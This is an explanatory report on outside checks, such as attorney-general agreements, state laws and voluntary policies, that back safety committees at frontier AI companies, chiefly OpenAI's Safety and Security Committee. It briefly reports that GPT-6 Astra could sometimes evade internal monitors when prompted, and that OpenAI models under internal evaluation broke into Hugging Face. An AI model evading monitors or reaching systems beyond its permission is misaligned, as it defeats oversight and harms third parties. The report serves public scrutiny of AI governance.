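# Outside Backstops for Safety Teams and Committees at Frontier AI Companies since 2024

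## What an outside backstop is, and how to judge one

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs people to assess whether a new model could do serious damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. These staff can press the company to delay the model, limit who may use it, or stop it altogether. They and the board committees that review their work make up the company's safety function, and they all serve an organisation that earns its money by releasing models.

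An outside backstop is a power, duty or agreement outside the company that supports the safety function if management ignores or weakens it. Several have appeared since 2024: conditions that two state attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring, state laws on transparency and whistleblowing, a European code of practice, agreements for government institutes to test models, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. None of them creates a general requirement for companies to get a public authority's approval before releasing a model, so much still depends on the companies' internal decisions.

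### Who tests, who advises, who decides, who can overrule

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 under rules it wrote itself, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies only to "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and "Critical" when it could create a new way for such harm to occur. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

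Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Their results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and may ask for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, the group also receives a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protection. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. The board sits above the CEO and can reverse these decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand reports and review decisions. The SSC can also halt a release, as Fortune (2025) described shortly after the restructuring.

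With Astra, the process played out in public over about four weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability, and that it was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet tighter security controls. By 1 September, the company was sure that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. In the same post, the company concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to.

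The safety function did slow this model down, but OpenAI made every judgement itself. None of the three posts disclosed what the advisory group had recommended or whether the SSC had reviewed the decision. OpenAI also had room to interpret its own rule. The 2025 framework called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objected that the company had rated Astra Critical without first updating the framework to specify those safeguards.

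Anthropic gives the decision to people in similar roles. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the CEO and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar risks anyway.

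### Why its independence is fragile

The safety function may need to contradict the people who staff and fund it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair for one-year terms, and decides what resources the work gets. Leadership can also act without the group's participation, because the framework denies the group any ability to "filibuster". That clause sensibly prevents an advisory panel from blocking the company by failing to meet, but it would also let a CEO in a hurry bypass the group. The SSC is further from management, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that it had any dedicated staff. A committee of part-time members without dedicated staff knows largely what management chooses to report.

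Information was the stated issue when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023. The board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023), "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was CEO again under a largely new board. The board kept its formal powers, and Zeff reported in *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* that the new directors could still overrule the CEO on any decision. But the episode showed how hard it is for a board to use its powers against someone the workforce supports.

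In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike left the company, and it dissolved the staff team they had led, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. Leike had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time and, as Fortune (2024) reported, accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Later that month OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC, led by four directors. One was Altman, the CEO, so he sat on the committee that was to advise the board on his own safety decisions. In September, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was no longer a member. Fortune (2024) interpreted the change as a response to concerns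 about conflicts of interest. The new arrangement was an improvement, and OpenAI adopted it voluntarily, as it had the earlier one.

### Release unless someone acts

A licensing regulator is a public authority that must approve a model before a company may train or release it. Medicines regulators work this way. In 2023, OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

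Unlike the present instruments, licensing blocks a model's release by default until the authority agrees. If the authority is short of staff or the test results are unclear, the model stays unreleased and the company has to come back with better evidence. Under the present instruments, the company can release the model unless someone intervenes, and that person has to learn of the danger in time, have a suitable power, and feel sure enough to use it.

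It is hard to be sure how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its safety policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Given such evidence, a licensing regulator could withhold approval, though this might keep a harmless and useful model off the market. But an outsider who has to justify an intervention will often let the release proceed.

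OpenAI gave the US government access to GPT-6 Astra before release. Altman confirmed in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the review was voluntary, and Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) noted that its terms were not public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), the federal framework expressly disclaims preclearance, and the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once it is on the market.

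California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, rests on a different idea, set out in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies gain the means to check. Such a law can produce knowledge that a licensing regulator would also need, but it does not delay a model's release while the checking goes on.

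### Five questions for judging a backstop

The instruments differ so much in legal form that it helps to ask the same five questions about each. All five concern cases where the safety staff object and management wants to go ahead.

1. Whom does it bind, and to what? An instrument may cover one company or all large developers, and it may demand a result (adequate safeguards) or only a procedure (a published document). The text matters too. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU code, while keeping in its Preparedness Framework some practices that go beyond legal requirements. A regulator who enforces the legal document may have no hold on the other.

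2. What does the outsider learn, and when? A report that arrives after release can inform the next decision but not this one. It also matters whether the outsider sees raw test results and internal objections, or a summary that management has approved.

3. Can the outsider stop a release, or only penalise it afterwards? A fine works by deterrence, and deterrence is a weak comfort for harms that nobody can reverse, which are the ones OpenAI's framework singles out for tracking. Nor is release the only dangerous moment. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing internal evaluation, so a power over releases alone would not have reached them.

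4. Does it give safety staff any protection or leverage? Employees usually know first. Protection means that they can report a danger without losing their job or their money. Leverage means that they can point to something management has reason to fear, such as a legal duty or an outside reviewer who will ask about the same test.

5. Who can change or withdraw it? A company can rewrite its own policy, the parties to an agreement can let it lapse, and a legislature can repeal a law or, at the federal level, displace a state's. A backstop that the company can remove during the dispute gives little support in it.

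### The questions applied to a voluntary promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case because it is among the most detailed promises of its kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of September 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment was specific, though it applied only to Anthropic.

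That changed in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. It still commits to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic itself judges whether such a situation exists, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

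Outsiders learn a fair amount from Anthropic but cannot stop a release. The company promises to publish a risk report, with redactions, every three to six months. It must bring in an outside reviewer if a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions hide something important. The reviewer sees an almost complete text and can publish criticism. Anthropic asks for these comments within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report, but it doesn't have to wait for them before acting. It discloses some decisions to use a new model internally only afterward, in the next report. Breaking the promise carries no penalty of its own beyond damage to Anthropic's reputation.

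Staff have more protection than one might expect. They can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose among several recipients, at least 200 of them see the unredacted risk reports, and the company promises not to retaliate or to use non-disparagement clauses to suppress safety concerns. These protections are useful as long as management intends to honour them. Under the policy, an employee who thought management had broken them would complain to the same company.

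The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. Some revisions tightened the policy, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust the right to request an outside review. Others loosened it. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard so that they no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that since the company can change the contents at any time, "the central principle is trust".

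Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite are worth considering. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and some of the protections it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It also credits the policy with several effects, including better filters against biological and chemical misuse and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months. A voluntary promise can evidently influence a company that wants to keep it, but it gives safety staff very little leverage once management has decided otherwise, so outside instruments have to provide that leverage.

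### The instruments by date

Most of the dates follow CSIS.

- May 2024: leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary.
- June 2024: the EU enacts its AI Act; the code of practice for general-purpose models follows in July 2025.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to testing by the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
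- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047; it takes effect in January 2026.
- October 2025: OpenAI accepts the restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar transparency law.
- By June 2026: CAISI adds testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
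- By June 2026: Illinois approves SB 315, which makes third-party evaluation compulsory.
- June 2026: a presidential order creates a voluntary framework for government access to models before release.
- 12 June 2026: the federal government uses export controls to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

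## What the attorneys general required of OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's safety committee gets its legal protection from charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than people, benefits all of humanity. Its certificate of incorporation, quoted in the November 2025 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI*, irrevocably dedicates its property to that purpose. To adopt a structure that suited investors better, the company had to satisfy the two state attorneys general who enforce that dedication.

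### Why two state officials had leverage

State attorneys general supervise charities because a charity's beneficiaries are usually too large and vague a group to go to court themselves. A California statute gives the attorney general primary responsibility for ensuring that charities follow their founding documents and for protecting their assets. It also covers nonprofits from other states that do business in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

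Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI in October 2024 after reports that it planned to become a for-profit company. She asked to review the terms before any deal closed, and Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) noted that she could in theory challenge the plan. OpenAI's proposal that December would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with charitable programmes in health care, education and science. It would also have removed the business from the oversight of state attorneys general, who supervise charities and whose authority over the company depends on the nonprofit controlling it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued in April 2025 that giving up control would itself breach the nonprofit's duty to the public. In May, after pressure from Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI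 agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The negotiations that followed were largely about what control would mean.

OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid a court fight. The $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless it converted to a more conventional company, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Part of SoftBank's $40 billion investment of April 2025 also depended on a restructuring, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit by an attorney general might have endangered this money by causing a long delay.

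The officials also faced pressure. OpenAI executives told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, although Altman wrote that he had assured Bonta the company would not make such a threat. Both attorneys general are elected. The first paragraph of the California agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

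Jennings hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis to support her staff in the talks. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025) that such interventions are rare and usually concern nonprofit hospitals. The restructuring agreements settled a very large charity case, so they bind OpenAI, which had put its business under a charity, but give the states no similar power over its competitors.

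### The committee's powers in the California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025) is a 28-paragraph contract between the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit. The PBC is not a party, so its duties come from its charter and from separate contracts with the nonprofit. Paragraphs 8 to 11 matter most to the safety function.

Paragraph 8 limits what the PBC's directors may consider on safety and security issues. Delaware law normally expects directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests, and Not For Private Gain had warned in May 2025 that the mission would have no priority unless the PBC's charter provided for it. The charter now requires the board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. A safety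 team that objects to a release can therefore tell the board that avoiding lost revenue is not a legitimate reason to go ahead. But the mission is to benefit humanity, so a director who favours a quick release can still argue that the public would benefit from it, or that a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead.

Under paragraph 9, the SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit and keeps the authority the nonprofit's board gave it in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. The nonprofit and the PBC must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The attorney general receives copies of the contract and any material amendments.

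An approval right would ordinarily mean that the PBC needs the committee's agreement before it acts, as in a small private licensing system with a few directors in place of a public authority. But the right only has to be consistent with OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI has disclosed little about that practice. If the SSC used to sign off on every major release, the contract probably requires it to keep doing so. If it instead received briefings and could step in when worried, the PBC may be able to proceed unless the committee objects.

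Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and bars the chair from sitting on the PBC's. Zico Kolter, who already led the committee, remained chair. He can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This access is valuable, but if management withholds a worrying test result from the directors, paragraph 10 does not give him access to it either. The other three members in November 2025 were Adam D'Angelo, the cofounder of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general with a background in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony. All three also sat on the PBC's board.

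Paragraph 11 lets the SSC require safety measures, up to and including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore hold back a model when the tests are inconclusive. Release is the only action the paragraph names as something the SSC can halt. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, guessed that the power would extend to training, and the broad phrase "mitigation measures" leaves room for that reading. The committee would need a broad reading to use the power in response to an incident during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

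The committee could also get help from inside the company. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its employees, models and research without charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who works with Not For Private Gain, told 80,000 Hours that the committee should in theory be able to call on PBC employees to help it oversee the PBC. Those employees would bring technical skill, but their careers would depend on the company they were helping to oversee.

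### What the attorney general sees and can enforce

The remaining paragraphs set out how the state follows what OpenAI does and what happens in a dispute.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Limit in a safety dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Within one year, at least one nonprofit director besides the SSC chair serves only on the nonprofit's board | All the other directors may sit on both boards |
| 17 | The PBC publishes a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year | It need not describe the SSC's decisions |
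| 18 | Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee are available to the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter or more often as needed | The SSC and its chair have no place in these meetings |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its own special share rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California | Model releases are not on the list |
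| 20 | The attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense | The experts review only the changes in paragraph 19 |
| 24 | The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes | There are no set penalties, and a dispute does not pause a release |
| 27 | The agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing | A future attorney general could consent |

These terms suit an official who protects charitable assets. The attorney general would get three weeks' notice if OpenAI wanted to sell control of the company, along with the right to all material facts and advisers paid by the nonprofit. But OpenAI could release a model over its safety committee's objection without notifying the attorney general, who would also have to find other funding for AI experts. Whitmer considered the schedule of meetings a minimum, because OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more. That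 is probably right, but the attorney general would have to suspect a problem already to make such a request.

Paragraph 27 is one of the memorandum's strongest provisions. Unlike Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI cannot withdraw from the agreement on its own.

Delaware's Statement of No Objection, issued on 28 October 2025, contains safety terms nearly identical to California's, but the paragraph numbers differ. The power to halt a release is in paragraph 9. The statement omits terms specific to California, such as the commitments on the headquarters and on charitable assets held there. Bonta and the nonprofit signed a contract, while Jennings declared that she would not object if OpenAI met certain conditions. Whitmer thought that either official could sue over a breach. Delaware's attorney general can also enforce the duties of the nonprofit's directors, which exist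 independently of the statement.

### If the committee orders a delay and the company refuses

Suppose the SSC orders OpenAI to hold back a new model for three months, and the PBC's management replies that it will release the model next week.

The committee's first recourse would be the approval contract. A release without the committee's approval would presumably breach the contract, and the nonprofit could then sue the PBC. But because the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, it might need a vote of the full board before it could go to court or even hire lawyers. That depends on the resolution of September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. When the restructuring closed, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so these directors would have to decide whether to sue a company they also direct.

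The nonprofit's board also has a quicker remedy, which is to replace the PBC's directors. It alone appoints them, and it can remove them by its own decision. New directors could order the CEO to comply, or replace him. The shareholders could do little to prevent this. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that they can remove PBC directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and that the nonprofit's own stake of about 26% makes such a vote hard to win. The overlap between the boards is again a problem, because most of the nonprofit's directors would be voting to remove themselves. Whitmer saw a possible advantage in the overlap, since directors who take their duty to the nonprofit seriously could settle the matter at once without having to persuade a separate group of people.

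Meanwhile, the attorneys general might not know about the dispute. The memorandum with the California Attorney General doesn't require notice when the PBC refuses an order from the SSC. The nonprofit must report a change to the committee's authority, but a single refusal leaves that authority unchanged on paper. The next quarterly meeting could be three months away, and it would be with senior staff of the PBC, which refused the order. The annual report could come later still. Both could easily come too late for a dispute over a release as quick as GPT-6 Astra's. The state would probably learn of the dispute from Kolter or another director, an employee, or a journalist.

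Once California's attorney general knew, he could sue in San Francisco. But his contract is with the nonprofit, whose committee had done its job. He would need to argue that the nonprofit had failed to keep control of the PBC, or had let the committee's authority become meaningless, and then ask the court to make the nonprofit enforce its rights. He could also rely on his general powers over charities, which paragraph 28 reserves. To stop a release planned for the following week, he would need an emergency order from a judge who had just learned of the model. Getting one seems possible if the committee had put its reasons in writing, but much harder otherwise.

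Jennings would have a more direct claim. If the nonprofit's directors failed to support their own committee, she could sue them for breaching their duty to the mission and its beneficiaries. The threat of a suit might matter more than the suit itself, because directors who care about their reputations would not want to explain under oath why they had let the company ignore them.

Shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the PBC's shares can also sue on the company's behalf to enforce the charter's rule that, on safety issues, only the mission counts. Whitmer knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission this way, but he thought the wording of OpenAI's charter improved their chances. The nonprofit could presumably sue this way too, since its stake is far above 2%. Members of the public have to rely on the attorneys general.

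A committee under pressure may also never order a halt. If the safety staff object but management insists and the SSC lets the release go ahead, nobody has refused an order or breached the approval contract, and the memorandum gives the staff no rights of their own. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could still intervene if the committee let a dangerous model go ahead for commercial reasons. They would have to prove those reasons from records that OpenAI has no standing duty to send them. The group therefore asked the attorneys general to make the committee record its important decisions in writing as it makes them, but neither agreement requires this.

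### A vague boundary and a condition on control

The PBC could also respond that the committee had no authority over the matter. The SSC's approval right and the mission-only rule both apply to "safety and security", which the memorandum does not define. Paragraph 8 extends the mission-only rule to everything the SSC decides, while paragraph 9 describes the SSC's role in terms of safety and security, so the scope of each paragraph depends on the other.

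A dangerous hacking tool would fall within any reasonable definition. It is less clear whether a military contract or a decision to relax a chatbot's rules on sexual content would. Whitmer thought the wording let the SSC at least argue that it may decide for itself what its job includes. If he is right, the committee's power over releases is very broad. The approval contract may contain a narrower definition, but OpenAI has not published the contract, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to disclose how it interpreted the phrase. The attorneys general can read the contract, but an employee who cannot is in a poor position to warn a manager about breaching it.

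The nonprofit can appoint and remove the PBC's directors, and veto changes to the PBC's mission, only as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. The nonprofit's own board decides whether to give them up. The 21-day notice rule does not mention giving up the shares, though the attorney general could reasonably treat it as a change of control. The memorandum does not make the SSC's approval right depend on the shares. But without them, the nonprofit could no longer replace directors who ignored the committee or veto changes to the part of the charter that puts the mission first. The plan to list OpenAI's shares makes this a practical concern.

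### First verdicts, and the officials' defence

In autumn 2025, opinions of the deal depended largely on what people compared it with. Whitmer called it clearly better than the December 2024 plan, arguably better than the situation just before the deal, and bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. Not For Private Gain also found it a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. It considered the approval right over safety decisions the most important gain, and wanted the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts.

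The group also noticed a financial incentive that had received little attention. The nonprofit will receive additional shares if the PBC's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, so the people who may have to slow the company down serve an organisation that benefits from rapid growth.

Other critics doubted that the nonprofit would ever act against the company. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Her coalition had wanted the state to transfer the charity's assets to an independent nonprofit, as happened when Blue Cross of California converted in the 1990s. In the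 same report, Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, argued that the safety committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, saw "a pretty active role" for the committee but wanted to know who would sit on it.

The agreements require a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, but that board decides who counts as independent. By Obsolete's count, four of its eight members plausibly did not qualify, because they worked for OpenAI or had other businesses that stood to gain from it. Todor Markov, a former employee quoted in the newsletter, was more hopeful. He thought the directors' legal duty to the mission partly made up for the overlap, since it gave the attorneys general something to enforce. Elon Musk's lawyer, who was suing to undo the restructuring, dismissed the arrangement as a "hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's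 *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

The officials replied that they had changed the plan substantially. Jennings described a long and intensive negotiation to put the safety mission ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control, and get it fair treatment in the deal. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions on charitable assets and safety after investigating for a year and a half. Both promised to keep watching, and Jennings told reporters that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

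The attorneys general's defence is convincing as far as the negotiation goes. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had no power to stop a model, and the states would have had little say over the company. But the officials had the most leverage while the deal was still open, when OpenAI needed their approval and had investors waiting, and they lost that leverage once it closed. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported that they wrote to OpenAI in September 2025 about "serious concerns" over ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers. The day before the officials approved the restructuring, the company announced changes to how the chatbot treats people in a mental health crisis.

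## Whether OpenAI has kept the conditions

By early December 2026, neither Bonta nor Jennings appeared to have published a finding on whether OpenAI had kept its side of the restructuring agreements. Outsiders can check some conditions, such as who sits on which board, because OpenAI announces its new directors. The conditions that matter most in a safety dispute are harder to check. OpenAI has not published the SSC's approval contract, the board resolution on the committee's authority, or the agreement under which the PBC supplies the nonprofit with staff and resources. It has also disclosed very little about what the committee decides.

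### The critics' scorecard

The most detailed public check comes from critics of the restructuring. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published a scorecard by five authors from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, including Tyler Whitmer. They used public information to grade OpenAI on 20 conditions. The numbers below refer to paragraphs of the California memorandum.

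| Paragraph | Condition | Grade, September 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both headquarters stay in California | Compliant | OpenAI is still in San Francisco |
| 2 | The nonprofit appoints and can remove PBC directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N shares |
| 3 | The PBC has the nonprofit's mission, unchanged | Compliant | No public change since the restructuring |
| 4 | The PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter | Compliant | The Charter is on the website |
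| 5 | Nonprofit directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public | Presumed compliant | No announced change |
| 6 | The nonprofit holds charitable assets in California | Presumed compliant | No sign of a change |
| 7 | Major changes to the PBC need the nonprofit's written approval | Presumed compliant | No sign of a change without approval |
| 8 | Only the mission counts on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The charter has the rule, but safety incidents cast doubt on the practice |
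| 9 | The SSC has an approval right | Presumed compliant | The committee exists, but the contract is secret |
| 10 | The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and observes the PBC's | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair |
| 11 | The SSC can require safety measures or halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| 12 | OpenAI keeps reducing risks to teenagers and others | Partially compliant | New protections, but also lawsuits over them |
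| 13 | The PBC gives the nonprofit staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No visible staff for oversight |
| 14 | A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Not yet due |
| 15 | Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' business ties |
| 16 | The PBC has conflict-of-interest policies and three independent committees | Uncertain | No public confirmation of the committees |
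| 17 | The PBC reports publicly on its mission every year | To be determined | No report yet |
| 18 | Leaders meet the attorney general's office regularly | Presumed compliant | Nothing about the meetings is public |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of certain changes | Presumed compliant | No known event that required notice |
| 21 | Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties | Presumed compliant | No public confirmation either way |

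The paper found OpenAI compliant with five conditions. It presumed compliance with eight more, usually because there was no apparent breach and no way to check further.

Their doubt about paragraph 8 is the most serious and the hardest to confirm. They based it on a year of safety failures, especially the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But paragraph 8 governs what directors may consider, and a company can fail badly at safety without any director considering revenue. Proving a breach would require board minutes or testimony.

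EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, was harsher in October. Its *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) accused the company of dropping safety from the wording of its mission and counted four safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved in about two years. Not For Private Gain's scorecard had graded OpenAI compliant on the mission. The two verdicts are compatible because the coalition objected to a change made during the restructuring, while the scorecard covered the months since.

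### Two formal requests for delay

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk lost in May 2026 because the jury decided that he had sued too late, as Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said his committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

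This is meaningful evidence because it came from a witness in court and suggests that management accepted both requests. It also helps clarify the vague approval right. If a request for data before a "final review" can hold up a model, OpenAI presumably waits for that review rather than releasing the model by default when the committee doesn't object. TechCrunch likewise reported that the committee had the final say on releases such as Astra, in an article that InternetUA carried in Ukrainian in September 2026.

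The testimony does not show that the committee could win a serious dispute. The public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Management may have agreed with the committee, or the delays may have done the company little harm. A committee that asked only for what management would accept would have the same record. Kolter had led the committee since September 2024, so one or both requests may predate the restructuring agreements. In that case, the agreements preserved an existing practice, and the attorneys general deserve less credit for it.

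The evidence is also limited because Kolter testified about two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and almost four months before it released Astra. OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee the investigation of the attack, but it has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier failures that led to the attack.

### Who works for the committee

Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to provide what the nonprofit reasonably needs, but it sets no minimum number of staff for the SSC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, to run its charitable programmes. It announced that OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba would lead its work on "AI resilience", which includes funding for independent tests of AI models and for basic safety research. Such grants could make the whole industry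 safer, but they do not give the SSC anyone to check the test results for OpenAI's next model.

Six months later, Not For Private Gain still found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the nonprofit had no CEO. Lack of money cannot be the obstacle, because the nonprofit has $167 billion and is the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

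Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a possible explanation at the Musk trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had lost sight of the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company.

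That may read too much into one answer. The question was about research, which the nonprofit was never meant to do, and Taylor could have given the same answer while taking the SSC seriously. Still, the restructuring agreements make the SSC, a committee of the nonprofit, responsible for overseeing safety. Taylor, who chairs both boards, left that out when he explained what the nonprofit does, and the nonprofit's hiring fits his description.

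PBC employees may be doing the committee's analysis, which paragraph 13 would allow. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many people work for the committee and who employs them.

### The second director

OpenAI has met the condition on a second director. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises CAISI, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

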